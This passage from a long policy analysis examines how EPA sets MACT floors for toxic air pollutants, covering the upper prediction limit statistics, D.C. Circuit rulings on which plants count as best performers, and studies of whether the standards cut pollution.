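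Under the Higher Floor Interpretation, EPA would average the top plants' results. Under the Lower Floor Interpretation, "average" would refer to each plant's own performance over time, and the floor would be the level that every plant in the top 12 percent achieved. In the invented example, the higher floor is 4 pounds and the lower floor is 6, the result of the weakest of the best five plants.

EPA received about 55 letters, most of them from companies and trade associations that favored the lower floor. Environmental groups, state and local governments and labor unions almost all favored the higher one. EPA chose the higher floor in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Category* (1994). It reasoned that Congress could easily have said so if it had wanted a level that every top plant met. Representative Collins, explaining an earlier version of the rule to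 the House, had spoken of "the average of the 3 cleanest sources." Senator Durenberger, one of the law's main supporters, had compared the MACT program to the Clean Water Act's, where EPA had long set BPT by picking out the best plants and averaging them.

Congress had not defined "average," so EPA said it could use the mean, the median or another reasonable measure. If the five top plants cut their emissions by 99, 98, 95, 94 and 93 percent, the mean is 95.8 percent and the median is 95 percent. The median of the best 12 percent is the 94th percentile of the whole industry.

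The choice mattered for the storage tanks in the chemical rule. Only about 8 percent of the medium-sized tanks had pollution controls, so the top 12 percent included tanks with and without them. The mean of that group matched no known technology, so EPA used the median. Two-thirds of the group had controls, so the median tank did too, and the floor required controls on tanks that held similarly volatile liquids. Under the lower reading, the floor would presumably have been no control, because the weakest tanks in the group had none.

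EPA said it would presumptively follow this reading in later rules, but that it was not binding.

### Room for bad days

Cole estimated that the units in the pool could exceed a limit set exactly at their average half the time or more. EPA therefore adds an allowance called the upper prediction limit (UPL). It estimates the level that a future compliance test would stay below 99 percent of the time if the plant performed as well as the best ones did. The variability factor in water permits has a similar purpose, but there EPA multiplies the average, and here it adds to it:

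UPL = mean + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

- The mean is the average of the best performers' results.
- s² is the variance, which measures how widely the results spread around the mean.
- n is the number of results in the data.
- m is the number of future test runs that a plant will average to show that it complies, usually three.
- t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table, Student's t-distribution. It rises with the level of confidence EPA wants, and it is larger when there are fewer results.

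For the best five plants in the example, the mean is 4. Their distances from the mean are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these add up to 10, and dividing by n − 1, which is 4, gives a variance of 2.5. With five results and 99 percent confidence, t is 3.747:

4 + 3.747 × √(2.5 × (1/5 + 1/3)) = 4 + 4.3 = 8.3 pounds

That limit is looser than the result of any of the five plants. The plant at 6 complies easily, and so does the sixth plant, at 7, which was not in the pool. In 1994 EPA rejected the industry's reading, which would have set the floor at 6, the result of the weakest of the five. With the allowance, the limit is weaker than that. EPA would presumably have added an allowance to the industry's floor as well, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the statistical allowance can loosen a limit by more than EPA's reading of "average" tightened it.

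Much of the gap comes from what EPA counts as variability. The spread in the example is entirely between plants. Even if each plant's emissions never changed from day to day, the formula would still give 8.3, because it treats the difference between a plant at 2 and a plant at 6 as day-to-day variation at a single plant.

State and local regulators made this objection to EPA's proposed limits for industrial boilers. NACAA (2012), the National Association of Clean Air Agencies, found that EPA had calculated the top plants' averages correctly to within a few percent but had generally overstated their variability. It argued that EPA should adjust the data to show only how much each boiler's own emissions varied. It also argued that EPA should not protect the weaker half of the top 12 percent, since those boilers perform worse than the average by definition and Congress had made the average the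 standard.

EPA sometimes has data on individual plants over time and can then include the variation within each plant. When it has only one test per plant, it can't separate that variation from the differences between plants. EPA also uses a different formula when the results are lopsided, with many low values and a few very high ones.

The 99 percent confidence level is also a choice. In the example, 90 percent confidence would lower t to 1.533 and the limit to 5.8 pounds, and the plant at 6 pounds would fail. Cole defended 99 percent as a reasonable level of protection for companies that perform as well as the best, who would then have a 1 in 100 chance of failing a test. NACAA replied that a plant that fails a test ordinarily gets a retest, and that it knew of no case where regulators had ordered a plant to close permanently over one failed test if the plant was willing to fix its equipment.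 It also noted that EPA had used 90 percent for an earlier set of mercury limits on power plants. NACAA's point about enforcement is strong, because the harm from an unlucky test depends on what happens afterward. The case for 99 percent would be better if regulators fined a plant for every failed test.

### When the best plant gets a weaker limit

The floor for new plants is the level "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source," so EPA bases it on one plant instead of an average. It should be stricter than the floor for existing plants, but the statistics used to calculate it can make it weaker.

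Suppose the best of the 40 plants is the one that averages 2 pounds, and that EPA has three test runs from it: 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2. The variance is 1.44. With only three results, t is 6.965:

2 + 6.965 × √(1.44 × (1/3 + 1/3)) = 2 + 6.8 = 8.8 pounds

The best plant emits half as much as the average of the top five, yet a new plant would get a looser limit (8.8 pounds) than an existing one (8.3 pounds). The best plant's variance is lower than the group's, but its limit is higher because its sample is smaller. When n falls from five to three, t nearly doubles and 1/n rises.

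NACAA reported that the calculated floor was weaker for new boilers than for existing ones in most subcategories of the boiler proposal. EPA had responded in 24 subcategories by tightening the new-boiler limit to match the existing-boiler limit. NACAA called this a step in the right direction but doubted that it was enough, because the best boiler must perform better than the average of a group that includes worse ones. EPA had also left unchanged the existing-boiler limits that rested on equally thin data.

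EPA made the same fix in its power plant rule for five limits on units that burn oil or oil-derived fuel. The D.C. Circuit later pointed to two such cases in EPA's rule for sewage sludge incinerators and called them an "anomalous result."

Two EPA officials, Parker and Shrager (2014), set out a method for avoiding the problem in *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*. They showed how quickly t falls as data accumulate. At 99 percent confidence, it is 31.82 for two results, 6.96 for three, 3.75 for five and 2.90 for nine. They concluded that EPA should not use the UPL with fewer than three results. With three to six, it should check whether it has used the right formula for the shape of the data, whether the plant with the lowest average is really the best one, and whether 95 or 90 percent confidence would give a more sensible limit.

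The second check changed the result for furnaces that make silicomanganese, an alloy used in steel. EPA was setting a limit on new furnaces' emissions of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of toxic compounds. One furnace had the lowest average, about 22 percent below the runner-up's, but its results were erratic. The runner-up had the same type of controls and a variance more than 100 times smaller. The first furnace's data gave a limit of 132.8 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with 71.7 for the runner-up's. EPA decided that the runner-up was the best performer and proposed a limit of 72.

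The same approach works in the invented example. If the plant that averages 3 pounds had runs of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, its data would give a limit of about 4.1. Keeping the original plant but lowering the confidence to 95 percent would give 4.9. Either change would put the new-plant limit well below the limit of 8.3 for existing plants.

The method leaves these judgments to EPA case by case. Parker and Shrager wrote that when a small dataset has a large variance, the agency uses its technical expertise to assess what emissions are realistic. Congress gave EPA a formula partly because it had lost patience with the agency's judgment, but EPA is again relying on its judgment for the best single plant.

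### A real floor: mercury from coal

The allowance can be large even when EPA has a lot of data. The 47 coal-fired power plant units in the mercury pool averaged 0.019 pounds of mercury per trillion British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the coal. The UPL was 1.13 pounds, which EPA rounded up to a limit of 1.2 pounds, about 60 times the average.

A small sample can't explain this, because with 47 units t is low. The formula implies a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.8 pounds, some 40 times the average. The likely reason is that EPA calculated the average from each unit's single lowest test, but included those units' other, higher tests when it calculated the variance. A unit could enter the pool because one test found almost no mercury, and its ordinary results would then widen the allowance.

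Cole's figures for other limits in the same rule show how much the allowance varies:

| Pollutant and type of unit | Units in pool | Average | UPL | Final limit | Limit ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, most coal | 47 | 0.019 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 62 |
| Mercury, low-grade coal | 2 | 1.07 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Arsenic, all coal | 130 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Filterable particles, all coal | 130 | 2,160 | 27,800 | 30,000 | 14 |
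| Sulfur dioxide, all coal | 130 | 63,400 | 144,800 | 200,000 | 3.2 |

All figures are in pounds per trillion Btu except those in the first and last columns of numbers. Rounding alone raised the limit for sulfur dioxide, an alternative measure for acid gases, by more than a third.

Some units ranked among the lowest mercury emitters partly because they burned coal poorly, which leaves unburned carbon in the exhaust for mercury to stick to. Many of the lowest emitters were 25 to 30 percent less efficient than the most efficient coal units in the pool. EPA still counted them when it set the floor for existing units. For the new-unit floor, it passed over the lowest emitters because their design differed from that of recently built units, and used the next-best unit. That unit's results were steady, and the new-unit floor came out at 0.00020 pounds of mercury per gigawatt-hour of electricity,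 about 65 times stricter than the existing-unit floor of 0.013. A floor based on the best plant comes out weaker only when that plant's data are few and scattered.

EPA makes one more adjustment when the best plants emit so little that instruments can barely detect it. If the UPL is less than three times the level a good laboratory can detect, EPA sets the limit at three times that level. For beryllium from new coal units, this raised the limit to 27 times the UPL. NACAA objected to the same practice in the boiler rule, arguing that EPA was counting measurement error twice because the variability in the test results already includes it.

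All of these allowances raise the limit, and the boiler comments give some idea of the total effect. Among boilers that burn coal in a fluidized bed (a layer of particles suspended in rising air), the top 12 percent emitted an average of 0.00075 pounds of particles per million Btu. EPA proposed a limit of 0.088, more than 100 times as high. NACAA also looked at mercury from oil-fired boilers. Of the 71 that EPA had data on, only four would have had to cut their emissions to meet the proposed limit.

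NACAA put most of the blame on how EPA chose the best performers. EPA picked boilers by their single lowest test but then used all of their tests to calculate the limit, so a boiler with one very good result could displace a boiler that was cleaner on average. NACAA also blamed the 38 subcategories EPA had proposed, each of which divided the data further. If EPA moves a few very clean boilers into their own group, the average for the rest gets worse, and the new group has so few tests that its variability allowance grows. Both limits end up looser, though no boiler's emissions have changed. NACAA recommended that EPA use the broader category's variability for any subcategory with fewer than about 50 test results.

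NACAA was commenting on a proposed version of the boiler rule, which it supported overall and expected to greatly cut mercury from boilers that burn solid fuel. Its evidence shows that a best-performer standard can require almost nothing of an industry's typical firm, even when the regulator's average for the plants it chose is nearly right.

### Going beyond the floor

After setting the floor, EPA decides whether to require more. Section 112(d)(2) lets it consider cost at this point, along with energy use and health and environmental effects other than those on air quality. A limit stricter than the floor is called a beyond-the-floor standard.

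In 1994, EPA decided against a standard stricter than the floor for the chemical industry's storage tanks. It estimated that the floor would cost $2.4 million a year and cut emissions by 370 metric tons, or about $6,500 a ton. The next level of control would have cost another $4 million a year and cut less than 100 tons more, at about $48,000 for each additional ton. EPA concluded that the floor was the most it could reasonably require. The floor was mandatory regardless of cost, so the tanks' owners would have had to meet it even at $48,000 a ton.

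In the power plant rule, EPA did set a limit stricter than the floor for mercury from low-grade coal. The two units in the pool averaged 1.07 pounds per trillion Btu, but their UPL was 10.6, and EPA set the limit at 4.0. It also proposed a beyond-the-floor mercury limit for new furnaces that make ferromanganese, another alloy used in steel. EPA had data from only one furnace, so the floor was 170 micrograms per cubic meter for both new and existing furnaces.

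A beyond-the-floor standard can therefore restore some of the strictness lost to the variability allowance, but EPA then has to justify the cost of cuts that the best plants may already have made. The 4.0-pound limit for low-grade coal went beyond the floor but was still almost four times the average of the two best units.

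## Which plants count as the best performers?

The Clean Air Act ties the MACT floor to what the "best performing" plants have "achieved." Companies, environmental groups and EPA have argued over those words in court for more than two decades. Challenges to national air rules go to the D.C. Circuit, so that court has decided most of these disputes. Some of its cases involve waste incinerators, which fall under section 129, but that section's floor provision is almost identical to section 112's.

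### Achieved or achievable?

In several early rules, EPA based the floor on a control technology instead of averaging the best plants' emissions. It identified the technology used by the median plant in the best performing 12 percent. It then set the floor at the emissions of the worst plant that ran that technology properly, even if that plant was outside the 12 percent.

In the invented industry of 40 plants described earlier, the cleanest five averaged 4 pounds per ton. Suppose the median plant of those five uses a fabric filter, 15 other plants do too, and the dirtiest plant with a fabric filter emits 20 pounds per ton. Averaging the cleanest five gives a floor of 4 pounds per ton, while EPA's method gives 20.

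The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged this method in *National Lime Association v. EPA* (2000), a case about cement plants. It left its best argument out of its opening brief, and the court let the method stand. The Sierra Club won in the D.C. Circuit's *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), which concerned incinerators and kilns that burn hazardous waste. EPA had set 49 floors for them and gone beyond the floor only five times.

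EPA argued that section 112(d)(2) requires cuts that are "achievable" and that the floor provision merely elaborates on this, so every plant with the chosen technology had to be able to meet the floor. The Sierra Club replied that Congress had deliberately used two different words, "achievable" and "achieved." EPA decides what is achievable, it argued, but the floor depends on what certain plants actually achieved, and Congress added it to limit EPA's discretion. The court agreed with the Sierra Club and found the text unambiguous.

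As a fallback, EPA argued that emissions sometimes rise even at the best plant, and that the worst plant with the same equipment shows how high they can go. The court answered that this works only if equipment alone determines emissions, and EPA's own records contained evidence against this. Some incinerators combined several devices, and newer filter fabrics performed much better than older ones. Among plants with the same type of control, dioxin levels ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic meter, a factor of 7,700.

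EPA had also calculated floors by averaging the top 12 percent and adding an allowance for variability. It dropped them because it could not show that the other plants with the same technology would meet them. The court thought this strongly suggested that the worst plants' emissions did not fairly represent what the best plants emit when they perform poorly.

EPA lost again in the D.C. Circuit in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a case about more than 500 brick kilns and over 50 ceramics kilns. Most large brick kilns with pollution controls used dry lime adsorbers, but the cleanest used better equipment, such as wet scrubbers. EPA first proposed a floor based on the better equipment. Brick makers objected that some kilns had no sewer to take a scrubber's wastewater and that other devices would disrupt production. EPA then removed the kilns with better equipment from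 its ranking and based the floor on the adsorbers.

EPA argued in court that "best performing" could take into account whether other kilns could install the same technology. The judges saw this as a reworded version of the argument they had rejected in 2001. They struck down the whole rule and told EPA that if it disagreed with the Act's requirements, it "should take its concerns to Congress."

A plant's past performance can count too. In 2005 Kohler, which makes toilets and sinks, installed a scrubber on a new kiln in South Carolina to comply with the rule that the court later struck down. It shut the scrubber off in 2009. EPA asked Kohler to turn it back on for a test, then used the results to set a new floor. Kohler objected that the data did not represent any operating kiln. In 2018 the court sided with EPA because the kiln had run with the scrubber for four years. Under the same reading,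 a law for AI developers would still count a safeguard that a company had introduced and later dropped.

### Does it count if a plant is clean by luck?

Clay is too heavy to haul far, so brick makers build their kilns near their mines. Some clay contains less toxic pollution, and kilns near it emit less. EPA ignored this difference when it set the emission floors for brick kilns. It said that it could not measure how much the clay affected emissions and that kilns could not switch to another kind. It also argued that a kiln "achieved" low emissions only through deliberate steps, not through the "happenstance" of its location.

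The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2007. It had already held in the 2000 cement case that the Act does not require a plant to have intended its low emissions. By the same reasoning, EPA had to set a floor even where the best plants had no control equipment, because those plants still emit some amount. EPA had declined to do so for cement plants and then for several kinds of brick kiln.

Sewage works face a similar problem, because they can't control what their customers put down the drain. Many burn their leftover sludge, and their trade association challenged EPA's limits on the incinerators. In *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit compared two hypothetical incinerators, one that receives sludge with 100 units of pollutants and emits 50, and another that receives 30 and emits 25. The first removes half of the pollution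 and the second only a sixth, but EPA ranks plants by what they emit, so it counts the second as the better performer. The association had not directly challenged that definition, so the court left it in place.

If only deliberate effort counted, as EPA argued in the brick case, the agency would have to find out why each plant was clean, and every dirty plant would have a reason to call its competitors lucky. Congress also listed "substitution of materials" among the measures EPA should consider when it decides how far to cut emissions, so it did not see control devices as the only way to cut them. EPA's position still has some appeal, because no company can copy another's location.

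A plant may be able to meet a floor based on cleaner materials without changing its own. EPA's later brick rule counted kilns with low mercury emissions among the best performers, whatever the reason their emissions were low. Brick makers complained that the rule would force them to buy different clay. EPA replied that a kiln could instead inject activated carbon, which captures mercury, into its exhaust. EPA's evidence came from other industries, but the court accepted it in 2018.

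### How bad a day can the best plant have?

Both sides accept that emissions vary. They disagree about how much of that variation EPA may build into the limit.

*Mossville Environmental Action Now v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2004) concerned vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make PVC plastic. A 1976 rule limited how much of it could remain in most types of PVC resin to 400 parts per million, averaged over a day. In 2002 EPA adopted the same limit as the new floor. There were only 28 plants, so the Act required an average of the best five. EPA admitted that it had not identified them and said it could not, because a plant's emissions depended mostly on which resin it was making.

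Louisiana told EPA that the state's permits were stricter than EPA's limit. EPA answered that the state limits were averages over longer periods and fitted particular plants' products. EPA relied mainly on three years of data showing that the plant with the lowest long-term average had once reached 397 parts per million. The court upheld the limit because EPA had connected it to a top plant's actual performance, and every plant had to meet it every day.

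That connection is thin. One bad reading at one plant justified a limit that all 28 plants had already been under for decades, and the court did not consider how much lower the best plants' limits could be if EPA averaged over a month or a quarter. It also did not consider EPA's refusal to go beyond the floor, because the environmental groups had not challenged it clearly enough during the public comment period.

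By the time of the sewage sludge case, EPA was using the upper prediction limit (UPL) to allow for variability. The Sierra Club argued that the UPL is neither an average nor anything a plant has achieved. EPA replied, in essentially one sentence according to the D.C. Circuit, that the UPL predicts the average of three future test runs and so "reflects average emissions." The judges doubted that Congress meant the average of a future test, and thought "average" more likely referred to what the best existing plants had already achieved.

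They were also troubled that the formula could give the best plant a looser limit than the group. This happened for sulfur dioxide from one type of incinerator, even though the best incinerator's results ranged from 0.31 to 2.26, while the group's ranged from 0.31 to 40.32 and averaged 9.38.

EPA had less data than the 12 percent rule seemed to require, so it used another formula, from an article about sample sizes in research on aging, to show that it had enough. The formula required at least 11 results for one type of incinerator and 14 for the other. EPA had 12 and 15 for the pollutant with the fewest results. The judges reran the calculation and found that a tolerance for error of 15 percent instead of 20 would have raised the first minimum from 11 to 14, more than the 12 EPA had. They said EPA had to explain its choices, though they did not accuse it of choosing the numbers to fit its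 data.

The court sent the limits back for a better explanation but left them in force. EPA supplied one, and in 2016 the court accepted the UPL formula in a case about boilers. In 2018 it accepted the formula for datasets with as few as three results. In the same decision, it rejected five limits for brick kilns. EPA had adjusted those limits because the formula's results looked unreasonable. For two of them, EPA had replaced the best kiln's data with the second-best kiln's without explaining how this fit a floor that Congress tied to the best one. EPA used the same kind of correction for silicomanganese furnaces, where it made the limit stricter. The formula is therefore safe in court, but EPA has to justify each departure from it, even one that gives a more sensible result.

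### A different best plant for each pollutant

EPA ranks plants separately for each pollutant, as it did for the mercury and particle limits on coal plants. In the sewage sludge rule, EPA defended this approach as its long-standing reading of the Act. Congress required a limit for each pollutant, and each limit must be at least as strict as the floor, so each pollutant needs its own floor. The D.C. Circuit started from that reading when it reviewed EPA's statistics.

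A plant owner can object that the Act refers to the best performing *sources*, which suggests that EPA should find the best plants first and then see what they emit. The choice of method can make a large difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that an industry has six plants and that EPA averages the best two and adds nothing for variability. Emissions are in pounds per ton.

| Plant | Metals | Acid gases | Total |
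|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If EPA ranks the plants separately for each pollutant, the metals limit is based on plants A and B and the acid gas limit on plants E and F. Both limits are 1.5 pounds. Plant A meets the metals limit and plant F meets the acid gas limit, but no plant meets both.

If EPA ranks the plants by total emissions, C and D are the best performers. They average 4 pounds of metals and 4 pounds of acid gases, and plant C already meets both limits.

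The separate ranking is much stricter, and it assumes that a plant can combine A's methods for metals with F's methods for acid gases. That is often reasonable if the methods are separate devices on the same chimney, but less so if whatever keeps A's metal emissions low also raises its acid gas emissions.

But ranking by total emissions, as in the last column, treats a pound of metals and a pound of acid gases as equally harmful. If metals were ten times as harmful, A and B would be the best plants. EPA would have to decide how much weight to give each of the many toxic pollutants, and questions like that held up its work before 1990. Ranking plants separately for each pollutant avoids this problem. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar approach under the Clean Water Act when it let EPA choose the best chemical plant for each pollutant.

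### Who belongs in the group?

Under the 2001 and 2007 rulings, the floor reflects what the best plants achieved, so some other plants may be unable to reach it at any reasonable cost. Judge Williams raised this problem in a separate opinion in the brick kiln case. The Act treats the floor as the minimum and the "achievable" level as something stricter, but for a badly placed plant the floor could be the stricter of the two. He thought EPA could draw subcategories partly to keep what the best plants had achieved within reach of the others.

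How much the grouping matters depends on how different the groups are. Suppose an industry has 50 modern plants and 50 old ones, so the best 12 percent of each group is six plants. If the best six modern plants emit an average of 4 pounds of a pollutant and the best six old ones average 20, the two floors are 4 and 20 pounds. If EPA combines the groups, the floor is the average of the best 12 plants out of 100. Suppose those are all modern and the second six average 6 pounds. The single floor is then 5 pounds, which is slightly looser for the modern plants and four times as strict for the old ones.

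Companies sometimes object to being put in a separate group. The D.C. Circuit's *Northeast Maryland Waste Disposal Authority v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) concerned small units that burn city garbage. EPA had separated units at plants that could burn more than 250 tons a day from those at smaller plants. Owners of units at the larger plants sued because their units had better pollution controls, which made their floor stricter than a shared floor would have been. They argued that section 129 calls for one floor for each category and allows EPA to distinguish among units only when it sets standards stricter than the floor.

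The court found the text ambiguous and accepted EPA's reading. But EPA's rule gave no reason for dividing units by plant size, and the judges wrote that they were "frankly, stunned." EPA pointed to an explanation in a 1989 proposal, but the court found this inadequate and sent the rule back. It left the limits in force, partly because it thought EPA could probably justify them.

Once EPA has defined a group of plants, it has to count every plant in it. EPA's rule for industrial boilers set limits for 18 subcategories, according to the petition for rehearing that EPA (2016) filed after the court ruled against parts of the rule. Williams Mullen's *DC Circuit Upholds Boiler MACT*, a law firm's account of the decision, says that EPA left certain unusually clean boilers out of its floor calculations. According to Justia's summary of *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), the court threw out the limits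 for every subcategory that would have been affected if EPA had counted all the boilers in it.

Leaving out a few plants can change a floor a lot. In the example of 40 plants, dropping the cleanest one raised the average of the best five from 4 pounds to 5. Dropping the two cleanest would raise it to 6 pounds if the seventh-cleanest plant emits 8 pounds.

The boiler ruling would have left the affected subcategories without limits until EPA wrote new ones. In December 2016 the court granted EPA's request to keep the old limits in force in the meantime, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016).

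The court applied the same principle to EPA's later brick rule, which let each kiln choose among mercury limits set per ton of brick, per hour or by concentration in the exhaust. A small kiln might emit little mercury per hour but a lot per ton of brick. In 2018 the court held that EPA may choose any reasonable measure of the best performers, but can't use several and let each kiln pick the most lenient.

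In the same case, brick makers wanted EPA to exclude kilns that stayed below the threshold for major sources of toxic pollution only because of their controls. The court let EPA include them. Under the opposite ruling, a kiln could have dropped out of the ranking because its controls kept its emissions low.

Subcategories remain the main legal way to loosen a floor for plants that can't meet it. EPA must give a reason for each subcategory, but courts will accept many reasons. If another industry were regulated by a best-performer rule, most of the lobbying would probably be about which companies belong in which subcategory.

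### Can one pollutant stand in for others?

The Act requires a limit for every listed pollutant that a category emits, but EPA often limits a proxy instead. For coal plants, it limited particles as a proxy for toxic metals. The court had already approved that proxy in the 2000 cement case, because the particles always contain the metals and equipment that removes one also removes the other.

In the PVC case, EPA used vinyl chloride as a stand-in for every other toxic pollutant from the plants. It argued that the same equipment controlled them all and that it did not need to identify each one. The court upheld the vinyl chloride limit itself but sent the rule back over the stand-in, because nobody could check whether the other pollutants rose and fell with vinyl chloride if EPA would not say which ones it meant. EPA had cited only some tables of what various plants emitted.

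Carbon monoxide is not on the list of toxic pollutants, but a boiler that burns its fuel completely emits little of it and few toxic organic compounds. EPA therefore used carbon monoxide as a stand-in for most of those compounds. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit asked EPA to explain this choice better. In the follow-up case, *Sierra Club v EPA* (2018), the court considered why EPA set no carbon monoxide limit for boilers below 130 parts per million, even where the best boilers emitted less.

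The judges took EPA to mean that below this level there were effectively no organic compounds left to remove. They wrote that this could well satisfy the Act if EPA said so clearly and had the evidence. Carbon monoxide is only an indicator of the toxic compounds, so making boilers match the lowest reading is pointless if it doesn't cut those compounds further. A benchmark based on a proxy needs a limit of this kind, or firms will spend money improving only the proxy.

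EPA has less freedom to replace an emission limit with a required practice. In the 2003 rule for brick and ceramics kilns, it required some ceramics kilns to use clean-burning fuels because it lacked the data to set a limit. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act allows this only when *measuring* emissions is impractical, and a lack of data does not show that. The judges added that the requirement would have had no effect on emissions because the kilns already used clean fuels.

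### After *Loper Bright*

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept any reasonable EPA reading of ambiguous text in the Clean Air Act. The Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find that Congress gave an agency discretion over a particular question. The decision did not by itself overturn earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*.

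The change affects the disputes above unevenly. EPA lost the argument over "achieved" and "achievable" because the court found the text clear, so those rulings never depended on deference. But the D.C. Circuit did defer when it let EPA set separate floors for groups of garbage burners, because section 129 was "at least ambiguous." Deference also helped EPA defend its use of estimates to set floors and its decision to count brick kilns whose pollution controls had brought them below the major-source threshold. Those rulings remain precedents, but courts would not defer to EPA on a new reading.

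EPA's use of subcategories for toxic air pollutants is probably legally secure, because Section 112 refers to the best plants in a "category or subcategory," which is clearer than the language the court interpreted in the garbage case. EPA's technical judgments should also be less exposed to challenge, because courts review them under a separate test of whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself. The sewage sludge ruling shows that this test was already demanding before 2024.

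Environmental groups objected that EPA had calculated its 2022 boiler limits from the data it had used for its 2013 limits and had deliberately left out newer results. EPA wanted the new limits to be consistent with the 2013 limits that were still valid, so that it would treat similar boilers alike. In September 2024, the D.C. Circuit (2024) held that using the older data did not violate the Act. The best performers for the 2022 limits were therefore the best boilers in a dataset about a decade old.

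## Did these standards cut pollution and spur better technology?

In 1990, Congress tied the limits on toxic air pollutants to the best-performing plants, copying an approach that seemed to have worked for water. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018), the common view was that the Clean Water Act's limits had greatly cut industry's toxic discharges during the 1980s. EPA's internal auditors later expressed doubts in *Effectiveness of Effluent Guidelines Program for Reducing Pollutant Discharges Uncertain* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2004).

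A fall in pollution doesn't prove that a standard caused it, because factories also close, states pass their own laws, and companies respond to bad publicity. Fraas and Egorenkov note that the toxic releases US manufacturers reported fell by 37 percent between 1988 and 1993, before the MACT standards could have had much effect, and by only another 10 percent over the next five years. To measure a standard's effect, researchers have to estimate what plants would have emitted without it, and few have tried.

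### Paper mills and chlorine

The pulp and paper industry is the best test because EPA applied both kinds of standard to it at once. Mills that bleach pulp with chlorine produce chloroform and traces of dioxin, both toxic. In 1998 EPA issued the Cluster Rule, which set MACT limits on mills' air emissions and BAT limits on their wastewater. Of about 490 mills, 155 had to meet the MACT limits, and 96 of those also had to meet the BAT limits.

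Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pollution at regulated mills with the change at similar unregulated ones. If demand for paper falls, for instance, emissions drop in both groups and the comparison cancels the effect out. They also adjusted for each mill's size, age and output and for the politics of its state. For mills that faced both sets of limits, they estimated these cuts:

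| Pollutant | EPA's forecast | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform released to water | 99% | 96% |
| Chloroform released to air | 99% | 99% |
| Toxic air pollutants overall | 59% | 17–30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% |
| Particles | 37% | No clear change |

The ranges come from two versions of the statistical model. Mills that faced only the MACT limits showed no clear reduction in toxic air pollutants.

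The chloroform figures are close to the forecast, but mills made most of those cuts before they had to comply. Gray and Shadbegian's year-by-year estimates imply that by 1997, the year before EPA issued the rule, a typical mill was already releasing about 93 percent less chloroform to the air than in 1991.

Their method can count such early cuts as effects of the rule. Suppose regulated mills release 100 pounds a year for five years, 20 pounds a year for the next five, and 10 pounds a year once the rule applies, while unregulated mills don't change. The regulated mills average 60 pounds a year before the rule, so they appear to have cut releases by 83 percent. But they were already down to 20 pounds just before the rule applied, so the rule itself cut releases by at most half.

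Fraas and Egorenkov (2015), in *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Rules Setting Best Available Technology Limits*, found that after EPA published the final rule, mills with BAT limits cut their toxic discharges little or no more than other mills did.

Mills had already been under pressure for years. Environmental groups sued EPA over dioxin in 1985, and in 1988 the agency told states to set water quality standards for it. Gray and Shadbegian cite *The Regulation of Toxic Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act* (Houck 1991), which reported that 36 states had set these standards by 1991 and that 88 of the 98 mills examined had dioxin limits by then. The industry's dioxin discharges fell from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995. EPA expected the Cluster Rule to remove only another 11 grams a year.

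Those state standards were harm-based, a type of limit that Congress had made secondary in 1972. They seem to have worked here, perhaps because regulators were targeting one notorious pollutant and knew which process produced it. But mills may also have been preparing for the Cluster Rule, which EPA proposed in 1993. Chloroform releases did not clearly fall until 1994. Gray and Shadbegian write that it is hard, even conceptually, to separate what mills did in anticipation of the rule from what they did under pressure from states and the public.

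Mills' chloroform and dioxin pollution clearly fell steeply, and regulation of some kind was very likely a major cause. There is much less reason to credit the BAT limits themselves. Both pairs of researchers think the Cluster Rule may mainly have made lagging mills catch up, as expected from a limit based on existing practice.

### Air rules in five industries

Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) set out to study 13 manufacturing industries that received MACT standards between 1995 and 2000, but only five had enough data. They compared the plants in each industry with plants that emitted similar pollutants but that EPA had not yet regulated, comparing paper mills with plywood makers, for example.

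The average plant in the printing sample cut its toxic emissions by between 60 and more than 90 percent, while EPA had expected 27 percent from the large publication printers that probably made up most of that sample. Paper mills cut theirs by 20 to 33 percent, against a forecast of 60. Oil refineries, drug makers and wood furniture makers cut theirs little or no more than their comparison groups did.

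These estimates are weak evidence about cause. Each of the two positive results lost statistical significance in at least one version of the analysis, so chance could explain it. The models accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in emissions. The sample included about half of the regulated refineries and paper mills, a third of the drug plants, and less than a fifth of the plants in the other two industries. The study's emissions data came from a national inventory to which companies report their own figures, and they generally calculate these instead of measuring them.

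The data may be too poor to reveal a modest cut in the other three industries. The standards may also have required little. Large refineries in cities had already upgraded their controls to meet earlier rules, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, an audit from the mid-1990s. Fraas and Egorenkov add that EPA has generally set its standards at the MACT floor. Because the floor includes an allowance for variability, a typical plant can meet it without changing anything, as NACAA found for oil-fired boilers.

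### Do uniform limits waste money?

In 1985 the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that holding every firm to the best technology wastes money, because a uniform limit ignores differences in firms' costs. It also discourages invention, they argued, because a firm that invents a better control makes its own requirement stricter. They preferred tradable pollution permits. Howard Latin (1985), Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity (1991), and Wendy Wagner (2000) defended technology-based rules, arguing that regulators can actually write and enforce them.

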